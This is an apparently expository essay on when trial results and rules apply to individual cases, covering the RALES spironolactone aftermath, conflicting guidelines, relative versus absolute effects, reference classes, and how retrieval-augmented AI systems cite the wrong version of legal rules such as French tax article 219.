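The dispute became sharper in the 1990s, when a group at McMaster University in Canada began to promote evidence-based medicine. The movement wanted doctors to rely on research, above all on randomised trials, rather than on habit and the opinions of senior colleagues. In *Problems in the "Evidence" of "Evidence-Based Medicine"* (1997), the American doctors Alvan Feinstein and Ralph Horwitz objected to the evidence the movement collected. It came almost entirely from trials and from analyses that pool them, so it left out many of the treatments and patients that doctors see. A trial compares treatments for an average participant, but a doctor needs the comparison for people with the same severity of illness, symptoms and other diseases as the patient. Feinstein and Horwitz accepted the principle of applying careful judgement to the best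 available evidence, though they did not think it was new. They also feared that the authority of the collection would lead to inappropriate guidelines.

David Sackett, who led the McMaster group, and several colleagues had already answered part of this criticism in 1996. In a definition quoted in *Evidence-based medicine* (Fernandez, Sturmberg and colleagues, 2015), they described evidence-based medicine as the "conscientious, explicit and judicious" use of the best evidence in decisions about individual patients, and practising it as combining that evidence with the doctor's own clinical experience. They added in their article that doctors use clinical expertise to decide whether the evidence applies to the patient at all.

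This is a good reply to anyone who thought the movement wanted doctors to follow trial averages blindly. It is a weaker reply to Feinstein and Horwitz, who complained that the evidence lacked the details a doctor would need, because even an expert needs information to judge from. The definition leaves the decision to the expert but doesn't say how to make it. Fernandez and colleagues, who are critical of the movement, argue that its practice also became narrower than its definition, because guideline writers accepted only trials as reliable evidence.

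Sackett's answer depends on an expert being present. A doctor who reads an AI's summary of a trial can judge whether the result applies to a particular patient, at least in their own field. When a patient asks a chatbot directly, no one makes that judgement unless the chatbot does.

### Spironolactone after the RALES trial

The history of the heart drug spironolactone shows what can happen when doctors apply a sound trial result to patients unlike those in the trial. Spironolactone makes the body shed salt and water but keep potassium. Many people with heart failure also take an ACE inhibitor, a common heart and blood pressure drug that raises potassium too. Very high potassium, or hyperkalaemia, can stop the heart.

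The Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study (RALES, 1999) tested spironolactone in people with severe heart failure. According to the review *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction*, the drug lowered the risk of death by 30%. Severe hyperkalaemia (high blood potassium) affected 14 patients on the drug (2%) and 10 on placebo (1%), a difference small enough to be chance. But the trial's doctors had taken precautions. According to *14.1 Heart Failure*, a summary of the trial by the drug's manufacturer, Pfizer, they excluded anyone with a potassium level above 5.0 mEq/L or a level above 2.5 mg/dL of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work badly. They then tested participants' blood every four weeks for twelve weeks, every three months for the rest of the first year, and every six months after that.

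In *Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study*, Juurlink, Mamdani and colleagues (2004) linked prescriptions to hospital records for more than 1.3 million people aged 66 or over in Ontario. Among those who took ACE inhibitors and had recently been in hospital for heart failure, the prescription rate for spironolactone rose from 34 per 1,000 patients in 1994 to 149 per 1,000 by late 2001, with an abrupt increase after the trial was published. Hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia rose from 2.4 to 11.0 per 1,000, and deaths associated with it rose from 0.3 to 2.0 per 1,000. The researchers estimated that in 2001 there were 560 more of these admissions than expected (95% confidence interval 285 to 754) and 73 more deaths in hospital (27 to 120).

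Juurlink and colleagues found no significant fall in readmissions for heart failure or in deaths from all causes. This is only weak evidence that the drug failed to help. The prescription rate rose by 115 per 1,000, so even if spironolactone cut deaths by 30% among the additional patients, deaths in the whole group would fall by only about 3.5% (0.115 × 0.30). A change that small is easy to miss.

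Ontario's heart failure patients differed from those in the RALES trial. Ko, Juurlink and colleagues (2006), in *Appropriateness of Spironolactone Prescribing in Heart Failure Patients*, studied 9,165 people treated for heart failure in the province's hospitals. Their average age was 75, compared with 65 in RALES, and half were women, compared with 27% in the trial. Of the 1,502 who left hospital with a prescription for spironolactone, 18% had raised potassium during their stay and 23% were also taking potassium supplements. Only 8% of patients had creatinine above the trial's limit, yet about 70% had at least moderate kidney disease based on an estimate of how fast their kidneys filtered blood. Muscle produces creatinine, and older people and women tend to have less muscle, so a limit that worked for the trial's younger and mostly male participants probably failed to exclude many older women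 with poor kidney function.

The pattern also appeared outside Ontario. HCPLive (2006) reported a study of another group in routine care, in which 6% developed severe hyperkalaemia, three times the proportion in RALES. Sixty of these patients had blood results that would have kept them out of the trial. AAFP's *Inappropriate Use of Spironolactone in Heart Failure* summarises a review in which only about 26% of patients who started the drug had medical records showing that they met the trial's criteria. The true share may be much higher, because 65% of the records did not grade the severity of the heart failure.

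A Scottish study found no such harm. In *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity*, Wei, Struthers and colleagues (2010) studied Tayside, a region of about 400,000 people, starting from the belief that doctors there managed the risk better than doctors in Canada. Among recent heart failure patients on ACE inhibitors, the rate of spironolactone use rose from 19.8 per 100 in early 1999 to 70.1 per 100 by late 2001. Over the same period, the rate of hyperkalaemia in outpatient tests fell from 9.9 to 6.9 per 100. The whole region had two hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia in the last quarter of 2001. If about a sixth of its people were over 65, a rise proportional to Ontario's would have added roughly seven admissions a quarter.

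Wei and colleagues credit careful monitoring. The number of potassium tests in Tayside doubled between early 1999 and late 2001, roughly in step with prescriptions. Mild cases of high potassium became more common while severe ones did not, which is what we would expect if doctors were catching the problem early. But the study had no comparison group and did not adjust for other risk factors. It also included younger patients, whom Juurlink and colleagues had left out, so monitoring is a plausible but unproven explanation for the difference.

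The Scottish data also support the trial's exclusions. Of the heart failure patients who developed hyperkalaemia, 76% had previously had a creatinine level above 220 μmol/L (2.5 mg/dL), the RALES limit. If monitoring explains Tayside's better record, then whether the spironolactone result applies depends on the clinic as well as the patient. It applies to someone with healthy kidneys whose doctor will keep testing her blood, but an otherwise identical patient without those tests should be more cautious.

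### Five guidelines and one patient

Guidelines raise a further problem, because several pieces of advice can each apply to a patient and still be bad advice together. Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005), in *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients*, invented a 79-year-old woman with five common conditions, all of moderate severity: high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes, osteoarthritis, osteoporosis and COPD. They then combined what the leading American and international guidelines recommended for each. Where the guidelines left a choice, they picked the cheapest and simplest option, with generic drugs and as few daily doses as possible. This is the resulting timetable for her medicines:

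| Time | Medicines |
|---|---|
| 7 am | Ipratropium inhaler; once a week, alendronate for her bones |
| 8 am | Calcium with vitamin D, hydrochlorothiazide and lisinopril for blood pressure, glyburide and metformin for diabetes, aspirin, naproxen for joint pain, omeprazole to protect her stomach |
| 1 pm | Ipratropium inhaler, calcium with vitamin D |
| 7 pm | Ipratropium inhaler, metformin, calcium with vitamin D, lovastatin for cholesterol, naproxen |
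| 11 pm | Ipratropium inhaler |
| As needed | Albuterol inhaler |

She would take twelve medicines in nineteen doses a day, counting two uses of the albuterol inhaler but not the weekly alendronate. Without prescription coverage, they would cost her $406 a month at 2005 prices. After taking alendronate, she would have to sit upright for half an hour. Under the guidelines, she would also have fourteen other tasks, including daily foot checks, several kinds of exercise, and a diet with limits on salt, fat and cholesterol.

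Some of the treatments work against each other. Naproxen, for her joints, can raise her blood pressure and weaken hydrochlorothiazide, the diuretic meant to lower it. Naproxen also increases the risk of bleeding when taken with the aspirin recommended for her diabetes. The diuretic can make glyburide less effective and raise her blood sugar, though the rise is thought to be small. Calcium can reduce the amount of alendronate in her blood, so she has to take the two at different times. The advice on exercise may also conflict directly, because the osteoporosis guideline recommends weight-bearing exercise, while the diabetes guideline warns that some people with advanced nerve damage in their feet should avoid it.

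In the earlier notation, each guideline has the form "if C then A", and the woman meets all five conditions. It doesn't follow that she should do all five As at once. Each recommendation holds only if nothing else about the patient changes the balance of benefit and harm, which the guideline leaves unstated, and her other four diseases may change that balance. A RAG system that retrieved the five guidelines and repeated them accurately could produce this regimen with a faithfulness score of 1.

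The guidelines gave doctors little help with treating the five diseases together. Boyd and colleagues reviewed nine guidelines, covering these five diseases and four others. Seven discussed older people or patients with other diseases, but only four addressed older people with several diseases. None addressed the total burden of treatment, and only the diabetes guideline compared how long a treatment takes to work with how long the patient is likely to live. Goodman and Boyd later made the same criticism of most single-condition guidelines.

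The woman is hypothetical, so the study shows the combined treatment that guidelines of the time recommended, not how often real patients were harmed. Boyd and colleagues assume that many doctors would in practice have dropped some of the drugs, but they note that nobody had worked out the best way to make such adjustments. They also worried that doctors paid for following single-disease standards could lose money by sensibly leaving out a drug.

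Writing a guideline for every combination of diseases is unrealistic. The researchers chose their nine diseases from the fifteen most common chronic ones in older Americans, and fifteen diseases can form 3,003 sets of five. Boyd and colleagues point out that guidelines for even a few of these combinations would be unwieldy. Such guidelines would also rest on very little evidence, because trials often exclude people with these combinations.

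## When evidence from other people can be applied to one person

Doctors who treated only patients exactly like a trial's participants would treat almost nobody. Defenders of trial evidence can accept most of the criticisms above and still object that withholding a useful treatment also harms people. The dispute is largely about what a doctor should assume when a patient differs from the participants and nobody has studied whether the difference matters.

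### A presumption in favour of the trial

In January 1994, Guyatt, Sackett and Cook proposed that doctors presume a trial's result applies to their patient. Their article, *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, was part of a *JAMA* series that taught doctors to read medical research. Guyatt, Sackett and Cook saw little question that the result applies to a patient who meets all the trial's entry criteria. For other patients, they advised doctors not to apply the criteria rigidly but to look for "some compelling reason why the results should not be applied", and expected that doctors would usually find none. For example, the result probably still holds for a woman who is two years too old for the trial, has a more severe form of the disease or has a second illness.

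Rothwell, who compiled one of the longest lists of the weaknesses of trials, takes much the same position. Pearce and colleagues quote Rothwell's view that doctors should assume a trial's results apply outside the trial unless they have specific reasons to doubt it significantly.

Karthikeyan and Pais (2010), in *Clinical judgement & evidence-based medicine*, defend the presumption that trial results apply to an individual patient because patients are much more alike than different. They expect that a treatment's benefit rarely differs much between patients, and consider it extremely rare for a treatment to help some and harm others. But they accept other diseases and a large difference in age as legitimate reasons for doubt. They also ask what a doctor would use instead of the trial. If a drug lowers the risk of death from 20% to 15%, a doctor who gives it to forty patients should expect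 six deaths instead of eight, a difference no one can distinguish from luck.

Some statistical evidence also supports this. If a treatment had very different effects on different people, we would often expect outcomes to be more spread out in the treated group than in the untreated group. *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?* found that in most trials the spread hardly changed or even shrank, and concluded that assuming a constant effect is usually reasonable. This is suggestive, but a drug that lowers very high blood pressure a lot and normal blood pressure a little would also narrow the spread, even though its effect varies from person to person. Comparing spreads doesn't help with yes-or-no outcomes such as recovery, because the proportion who recover determines the spread. It therefore can't supply the missing third equation in the earlier example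 of the 100 patients.

In *Rationality and the generalization of randomized controlled trial evidence* (2013), Fuller calls the presumption a double standard because it requires compelling reasons against applying a result but much weaker reasons in favour. The main reason in favour is that a treatment's relative effect tends to be similar from one trial to the next. But those trials tend to recruit similar people. In a review of 283 trials that Fuller cites, 81% of the trials excluded patients because of common additional illnesses and 54% because of commonly prescribed drugs. Agreement among such trials shows that the result is repeatable in the type of patient they recruit, but it is poor evidence about the patients they all excluded.

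I think most defenders would have to concede that Fuller is right about the evidence, but a doctor still has to presume something. How strong the presumption should be seems to depend on the treatment. It is easiest to accept when the treatment is safe and the disease is dangerous, and it is safer for benefits than for harms. Spironolactone may have helped Ontario's patients about as much as it helped the RALES participants, but the Ontario patients' risk of dangerous potassium levels was clearly different.

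### Relative and absolute effects

Even when a result applies perfectly to two patients, the right decision can differ between them. Guyatt and colleagues use the example of a treatment that lowers the risk of death from 20% to 15%. This is an absolute reduction of five percentage points and a relative reduction of 25%, because the treatment prevents a quarter of the deaths that would otherwise occur. Suppose the treatment also seriously harms 1% of people who take it. If the same relative reduction holds for someone whose baseline risk, the risk without treatment, is only 2%, the treatment lowers that person's risk of death by 0.5 percentage points and carries a 1% risk of serious harm.

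| | Higher-risk patient | Lower-risk patient |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without treatment | 20% | 2% |
| Risk with treatment | 15% | 1.5% |
| Relative reduction | 25% | 25% |
| Absolute reduction | 5 points | 0.5 points |
| Patients treated to help one | 20 | 200 |
| Serious harms among that many patients | 0.2 | 2 |

For people like the first patient, the treatment prevents five deaths for every serious harm it causes. For people like the second, it causes two serious harms for every death it prevents. If the harm is as bad as the death, the first patient should take the treatment and the second should not. With a relative reduction *r*, a baseline risk *b* and a risk of harm *h*, the benefit exceeds the harm when

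*r* × *b* > *h*

If a treatment reduces the risk of death by a relative 25% (*r*) and causes a harm as bad as death in 1% of people (*h*), its benefit and harm are equal for a person whose baseline risk of death is 4%. If the harm is half as bad as death, they are equal at a baseline risk of 2%.

Guyatt and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to beta blockers, heart drugs that reduce deaths after a heart attack by about a quarter. A fit 40-year-old man who has had a small heart attack may have a 1% risk of dying within a year, so doctors would have to treat 400 such men to save one. For an older smoker with a 10% risk, the number is 40. If the drugs cause troublesome fatigue in a tenth of patients, 40 people would suffer it for each life saved in the first group, and four in the second. This trade-off is less severe than it looks because patients who become tired can stop taking the drug,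 whereas stopping a drug can't undo a major bleed.

A passage stating that a drug "cuts deaths by a quarter" could therefore be accurate for both men but support the wrong decision for one of them. A RAG system would need the baseline risk to tell them apart, and a summary of the trial may well not include it.

### How stable relative effects are

The calculation assumes that the relative reduction stays the same when the baseline risk changes. Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022) tested this by comparing trials in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*. They reanalysed 64,929 meta-analyses from the Cochrane Library, a large collection of reviews of medical evidence. A meta-analysis pools several studies of one treatment, and the statistic *I*² estimates how much of the variation among their results reflects real differences rather than chance. *I*² was more than one percentage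 point higher for the absolute difference than for the relative measures in about 40% of the meta-analyses, and more than one percentage point lower in 10 to 15%.

This supports the usual view that relative effects vary less, but the number of meta-analyses makes that support look stronger than it is. *I*² can be inaccurate when a meta-analysis includes few studies, and critics have argued that the standard tests detect variation in absolute differences more readily than in odds ratios, one of the relative measures. The researchers present the result only as supporting evidence. Fuller's objection also applies, because pooling thousands of trials does not add the patients those trials excluded.

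"The relative effect" is also ambiguous, because whether it is the same for both patients depends on whether we count deaths or survivors. The treatment in the table multiplies the risk of death by 0.75 for both patients, but it multiplies the first patient's chance of survival by 1.06 (85/80) and the second's by 1.005 (98.5/98).

Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, use Russian roulette to show when the second way of counting is better. A bullet in one of six chambers kills a sixth of those who would otherwise have lived, so it multiplies everyone's chance of survival by 5/6. This raises a 1% risk of death to 17.5%, which is 17.5 times as high, but raises a 50% risk to 58.3%, which is only 1.17 times as high. Applying the second person's relative risk to the first would predict a risk of about 1.2% instead of 17.5%. In this simple model, the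 risk ratio is the natural measure for a treatment that prevents deaths, and the survival ratio is the natural one for a treatment that causes them. This partly justifies the table's assumption that the benefit shrinks with the baseline risk while the harm stays at about 1%.

Colnet and colleagues nevertheless argue that the absolute difference is the easiest measure to adjust for a new population, because a researcher needs to know only the characteristics that change the effect and differ between the populations. For other measures, the researcher generally also needs to know every characteristic that predicts the outcome and differs between the populations. This is compatible with the Cochrane evidence, because relative effects may well vary less without adjustment while absolute differences may still be easier to adjust.

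The patients at highest risk may also not always gain most from treatment. In *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009) derived a hypothetical model in which people at moderate risk benefit more than people at either extreme. Trials have since produced examples of this pattern.

### Predicting risk within a trial

A better approach than assuming a constant relative effect is to check it in the trial's own data. Kent, Paulus and colleagues (2020), in *The Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) Statement*, set out how to do so, with a panel of sixteen experts. The method they recommend most strongly is risk modelling, which has three steps:

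1. Take a model that predicts a person's risk of the outcome from several characteristics at once, such as age, blood pressure and kidney function.
2. Use it to sort all the trial's participants by predicted risk, for example into quarters.
3. Compare treated and untreated participants within each quarter, and report the relative effect, the absolute effect and any serious harms.

The model should preferably come from other patients. If none exists, researchers can build one from the trial, but they should include both groups and ignore who got the treatment. A model built only from the untreated group would fit that group slightly too well, which can create false differences between the quarters.

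The panel expected risk modelling to be most useful when a treatment works overall, does some serious harm and goes to people with widely varying risks. One of its examples is RITA-3, a trial that compared invasive and non-invasive treatment for people with a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart. Bad outcomes were about eight times as common among the 12.5% of participants at highest risk as among the 25% at lowest risk. Invasive treatment was worth its harms for the high-risk patients but did not benefit the low-risk patients, so the trial's average result did not describe either group well.

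The panel was more cautious about effect modelling, in which researchers search directly for effect modifiers such as age or kidney function. Whether a factor counts as an effect modifier depends on how the effect is measured. In the table above, baseline risk changes the absolute effect but not the relative effect. *The PATH Statement Explanation and Elaboration Document* (Kent, van Klaveren and colleagues, 2020) therefore recommends judging clinical importance by the absolute difference, and by whether it varies enough between patients to change the decision.

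Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, reviewed 65 reports, covering 162 trials, that cited the statement and used such models. In 24 reports, the variation in treatment effect was credible and large enough to matter for treatment. The reviewers rated 87% of the claims from risk models as credible, compared with 32% of those from effect models. Kent was one of the four reviewers, and their scoring favoured risk models by design, since it rewarded testing a single modifier chosen in advance. Still, effect models were inconsistent. Two teams applied the same type of algorithm to the same pair of blood pressure trials, and only one found that the effect varied.

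The individual examples are probably more persuasive than the totals. In a trial of people with cancer, apixaban roughly halved the rate of blood clots, but the two-thirds of participants whose predicted risk was below 8% did not benefit and bled more. In trials of surgery for prostate cancer, the relative benefit was the same at every level of risk, but for the quarter of current patients at lowest risk, surgery would reduce deaths from the cancer over fifteen years by only about 0.2 percentage points. An implanted defibrillator mainly helped heart failure patients in the middle of the risk range, much as the 2009 model would predict. Selby and colleagues suspect that in such cases the patients at highest risk were often too ill for the treatment to help.

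### Star signs and other subgroups

A trial's average may be too coarse to apply to one patient, but chance can make the result for people exactly like the patient misleading. ISIS-2, a trial published in 1988, gave aspirin to people with suspected heart attacks. Aspirin clearly saved lives overall, but Pearce and colleagues recount that participants born under Gemini or Libra did slightly worse with it. In an earlier trial, ISIS-1, the benefit of the treatment was four times as great for Scorpios. The investigators divided people by star sign, which nobody thinks affects heart drugs, to demonstrate this effect of chance.

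Testing more subgroups raises the chance of finding a difference that isn't real. If a researcher tests twelve subgroups that don't truly differ, and each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, assuming the tests are independent. Small subgroups also give imprecise results. In an example from Guyatt and colleagues, a trial with 1,000 people in each group finds a 25% relative reduction in deaths, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 41%. With 100 people in each group and the same death rates, the interval runs from a 38% increase to a 59% reduction. If the larger trial were divided into ten equal subgroups, each would have about that much uncertainty.

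Guyatt and colleagues advise believing a subgroup difference more readily if it is large, unlikely to be due to chance, predicted in advance, one of very few tested and seen in other studies. Karthikeyan and Pais add that the difference should make biological sense. That test rules out differences between star signs, such as Gemini and Libra, but it is weak for age, sex or diabetes because someone can usually think of a mechanism afterwards. Patients also belong to many subgroups at once, so an older woman with diabetes could find different results for older people, women and people with diabetes in the same trial.

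Retrieving passages by similarity makes this mistake easy to make. If a man mentions that he is a Gemini and asks about aspirin after a heart attack, the passage closest to his question may be the one about Geminis, even though the general result is much better evidence for his decision.

### Moving a result to another population

When a subgroup difference is real, researchers can use it to predict the average effect in a population with a different mix of people. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when this is legitimate. In the simplest case, their transport formula is:

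*P*\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) *P*\*(*z*)

*P* refers to the trial and *P*\* to the new population, *x* is the treatment, *y* is the outcome and *z* is a characteristic such as age group. "do(*x*)" means that someone gives people the treatment, as in a trial, rather than just observing who takes it. The formula weights the trial's result for each age group by that group's share of the new population, then adds up the weighted results. The average effect in the new population is this total with treatment minus the total without it.

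Suppose that a drug changes a symptom score by −4 points in younger people, which is an improvement, and by +1 point in older people. In a trial whose participants are 80% young, the average effect is

0.8 × (−4) + 0.2 × 1 = −3

In a population that is 80% old, it is

0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 1 = 0

The drug looks good in the trial and useless in the new population, although it has the same effect on each age group in both.

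The formula assumes that the trial is free of bias and that the treatment and outcome are the same in both populations. The characteristic *z*, here age, must be measured as it was before treatment. Every age group in the new population must also appear in the trial, because the formula needs a result for each group. The most demanding assumption is that people in the same age group would respond alike in both populations, so that *z* captures every difference that changes the treatment's effect. If the new population also has worse kidneys, and kidney function changes the effect, adjusting for age alone is not enough.

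Researchers often apply the same idea by reweighting individual participants. In the example, each older participant has to count sixteen times as much as each younger one. If the trial had 100 participants, the new estimate would depend mainly on the twenty older ones and would be about as precise as one from a trial of 31 people.

The weights also depend on good data about the new population. Stewart, Brantner and colleagues (2025), in *Weight a Minute*, simulated a diabetes drug trial and reweighted it to match several real data sources. Coronary artery disease affected 25% of people in the source they considered most representative of Americans with type 2 diabetes, but 58% in a diabetes registry that drew mostly on heart clinics. Reweighting to the registry estimates the drug's effect in the registry's patients, and that estimate is biased for people with diabetes in general. The bias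 grew as the data became less like the intended population, and the researchers conclude that weighting can't make up for unrepresentative data.

For one person, the sum has only one term. An older woman is 100% old, so her best estimate is +1, and the −3 and the 0 don't apply to her. The formula adjusts an average from one group to fit another, but someone still has to decide which characteristics define her group.

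### The choice of reference class

A reference class is the group whose statistics we use to estimate a probability for one person. Suppose a 70-year-old man runs every day and is considering the treatment in the table. Among men his age, 20% have the bad outcome. Among regular runners, most of whom are younger, 2% do. He should take the treatment if his risk is 20% but not if it is 2%, and nobody has followed enough 70-year-old runners to estimate the rate for men like him.

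Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and they long considered it a difficulty for people who define probability as a frequency in a group. Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the other main theories of probability face it as well. In Hájek's view, we should treat probabilities as relative to a class. The 20% and the 2% are then both correct, and the man has no risk of his own that is independent of a class. This removes the apparent contradiction but doesn't tell him which number to act on.

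An older answer, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is good advice when one class lies inside another, such as men of 70 within men. It fails for the runner because neither of his classes contains the other. ISIS-2 also shows why the reliability of the statistics matters as much as the narrowness of the class.

Medicine has mostly avoided choosing among reference classes by using a very broad one. Kent and co-authors, in an abstract in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2020*, describe the whole trial population as the traditional class. *Graphing and reporting heterogeneous treatment effects through reference classes* (Watson and Holmes, 2020) proposes that trials instead show how treatment effects vary by reference class. For the PATH panel, the best way to divide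 patients is the one that best separates future patients who benefit from those who don't, which researchers can test on new data. A model could combine the runner's age and exercise even if few people share both. But it would have to assume something about how the two combine, and two models that predict equally well overall can still give him different risks. The panel accepts that individual patients have no uniquely identifiable risk.

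### The extrapolator's circle

Each of these methods requires knowing something about a person or population the trial did not study. This creates a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel called the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). To apply a result from one group to another, we need to know that the two are alike in the relevant ways. But if we already knew how the treatment worked in the second group, we would not need the result from the first. This adds to Cartwright's point about the missing premise, because it suggests that anyone who could supply the premise would not need the trial.

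Steel replies that partial knowledge can be enough. If we know the steps by which a treatment works, we can compare the two groups only at the steps where they are likely to differ. Sometimes we need to compare them only at a late step, because any earlier difference that mattered would show up there. A doctor who starts a patient on spironolactone can test her potassium soon afterwards. The test checks one important way she might differ from the trial's participants, but the trial is still needed because the test doesn't show whether the drug will prolong her life.

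The reply depends on how well we understand the steps by which a treatment works. Guyatt and colleagues describe three drugs that suppressed abnormal heartbeats after a heart attack. Since such heartbeats can precede fatal ones, doctors reasonably expected the drugs to save lives. In trials, more patients died on the drugs than on placebo. A doctor who had checked only that the abnormal heartbeats stopped would have concluded that the drugs were helping. Steel seems to be right that the circle can be broken, but doing so requires a well-understood mechanism, which doctors lack for many treatments.

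### Treatment effects and legal rules

RAG systems retrieve benefit rules and tax guidance as well as medical evidence, and the presumption in favour of applying a trial's results does not extend to rules. Bodies change gradually, so a woman two years too old for a trial will probably respond much as its participants did. But a woman two years too young for Pension Credit gets nothing, even if there is no compelling reason to treat her differently from someone who qualifies, because the rule sets a minimum age.

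The transport formula can combine effects measured in younger and older people into a useful prediction for a mixed population, but averaging Iowa's and Oklahoma's Medicaid limits does not help someone applying in Oklahoma. In medicine, a study of people similar to the patient is often still good evidence, whereas a neighbouring state's rule is the wrong rule, however similar its wording.

Other lessons apply to both fields. Answers require facts about the user, and the most specific match can mislead, as the passages about Geminis and the 2016 minimum wage do.

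The contrast between law and medical advice is not perfectly sharp. Laws use terms such as "reasonable" that have no exact boundary, and medical advice contains some exact limits. For example, American and British regulators set different cut-off weeks for ibuprofen in pregnancy. The danger to a baby presumably changes gradually rather than jumping at either cut-off, but regulators have turned it into a rule that people can follow, and a pregnant woman is right to follow it.

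If a paper says only that "patients over 75 were excluded", an AI system needs the reason for the exclusion before it can apply the result to a 77-year-old woman. The researchers may have wanted participants who could travel to the clinic, in which case she can probably rely on the result. Or they may have feared that the drug would harm older people, in which case she should not take it without a doctor's advice.

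## Rules that hold only for a certain date, place or class of person

The scope of a legal rule is usually on record. A tax rate, for example, has a recorded start date and often an end date. An AI system can still give the wrong rate by accurately repeating and citing a genuine text that applies to a different year, state or group of people.

### One article number, five tax rates

Article 219 of the French tax code sets the standard rate of corporate income tax. The rate was 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020 and 26.5% in 2021, and has been 25% since 2022. Suppose a company checking an old return asks a chatbot for the 2018 rate and gets 25%, with a link to article 219. The link works and the current article supports the number, but the answer is wrong for 2018. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) calls this error temporal misgrounding, which happens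 when a system retrieves and cites the version of an article now in force although an earlier or future version applies.

A search can miss the 2018 text because many collections hold only current law. Adding the old versions makes that text available, but similarity search has almost no way to choose among them. The versions of article 219 share a number, a subject and nearly all their wording, so an embedding model places them very close together.

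The geometry limits how well any question can separate them. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the vectors of two versions and *q* the vector of the question, all scaled to length 1. The cosine similarity is then *q* · *p*, and

|*q* · *p*₁ − *q* · *p*₂| ≤ ‖*p*₁ − *p*₂‖

The question's scores for the two versions can't differ by more than the distance between the versions. If the versions have a cosine similarity of 0.999, that distance is about 0.045, and the difference in scores will usually be smaller still. The system will rank one above the other, but the ranking may not depend on the date. The French database keeps each version's dates in separate fields, so the text the embedding model processes may not include them.

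Embedding models also represent numbers poorly, and a number is often all that changes when a rule is updated. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With four-digit numbers they did no better than guessing. The test left out dates, so it is only indirect evidence about years, which also have four digits.

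Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025), in *VersionRAG*, tested how well search handles different versions of software documentation. They indexed every version and asked 20 questions that each named one, such as how stable a function was in version 20.19.0 of Node.js. Ordinary similarity search led to correct answers for 55% of the questions, while a search restricted to the named version led to correct answers for all of them, though the sample was small.

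Sometimes a search misses the document that matters because the document and the question use different words. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of a note announcing that a new software release had fixed a security flaw. For a question about the flaw, the note ranked 420th among 2,300 documents, because it used the vocabulary of software releases and the question used that of security flaws. The system found the original warning and answered that no fix existed.

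### The French tax benchmark

Cymbler and colleagues collected 32,436 versions of articles from French tax law. The versions are dated from 1938 to 2031 and include law that parliament has passed but that has not yet taken effect. One article, on tax-exempt income, has 94 versions.

The researchers then put 209 questions about 33 articles to eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and five open-weight models. Each question asked for a value, typically an obscure allowance or threshold, on a particular date. An answer was correct only if it gave both the right article number and the exact value. A simple program marked the answers, because a language model might share the bias toward current law that the test was meant to detect. Since 175 of the questions contained the article number, the scores depend almost entirely on the value.

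The experiment had three main conditions. The last row of the table shows a control, in which the researchers supplied the right version of the right article.

| What the model received | Correct answers | Right version retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 3.0% | Not applicable |
| The right article, in its current version | 2.7% | 0% |
| Five articles found by search, each in the version for the question's date | 98.3% | 99% |
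| The right article, in the version for the question's date | 99.1% | 100% |

The retriever in the third row finds the article first and the version afterwards:

1. Before any question arrives, it indexes three versions of each article: the earliest, the middle one and the latest. This gives it a good chance of recognising an article whose wording has changed over the decades.
2. It searches this index twice, once by embedding similarity and once by keywords.
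3. It merges the two rankings, favouring passages near the top of either, and keeps the five best articles.
4. For each of the five, it looks up the full history and takes the version in force on the question's date.
5. It passes those five texts to the language model.

For the 2018 question, similarity search only has to find article 219, the kind of task it does well. Comparing dates then selects the version that took effect on 1 January 2018. The retriever missed the right text for only two questions, both about an article that ranked outside the top five.

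The test's design partly explains the low scores. Cymbler and colleagues dropped any question that one of the models had answered without documents in four attempts. They also selected questions whose current text lacked the right value, which is true of 208 of the 209. The design also explains the 0%, because a collection of current law cannot return an old version. The researchers acknowledge all this. The 2.7% is therefore not an estimate of how often an ordinary system misleads its users, many of whom presumably ask about this year's tax. Other legal test sets help little with that estimate, since only three of the 317 questions in Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli's *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026) depend on jurisdiction or time.

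In the second and fourth rows, the models received the same prompt and the same article, and only the article's version differed. Correct answers rose from 2.7% to 99.1%. The models could therefore answer the questions when given the right version, and the wrong version explains nearly all the failures. Using a stronger model did not make up for having the wrong text. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 3.3% with the current version, while the weakest of the eleven models scored 95.2% with the full retriever.

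I would be cautious about expecting 98.3% in practice. The questions gave a date and usually the article number, but a shopkeeper who asks about "the year we opened" gives neither. The retriever is also proprietary, so other researchers can check its recorded answers but can't rerun it. Cymbler and colleagues did not test searching all the versions without a date filter, so the best evidence on that is still the small Node.js test.

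### German statutes and web search

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) examines the same problem with 312 questions based on six German statutes. The questions put the date inside a story instead of asking for the law of a given year. In one, a police officer stops a driver on 3 March 2017, suspects drunk driving and orders a blood sample without asking a judge, although one is available. The order was unlawful then, but since 24 August 2017 the police have been able to order such samples themselves in certain traffic cases, so a system that applies current law gets the opposite answer. In another, an auditor's negligence in March 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. The law then capped the auditor's liability at €1 million, but under the current cap of €1.5 million the auditor would be liable for the whole loss.

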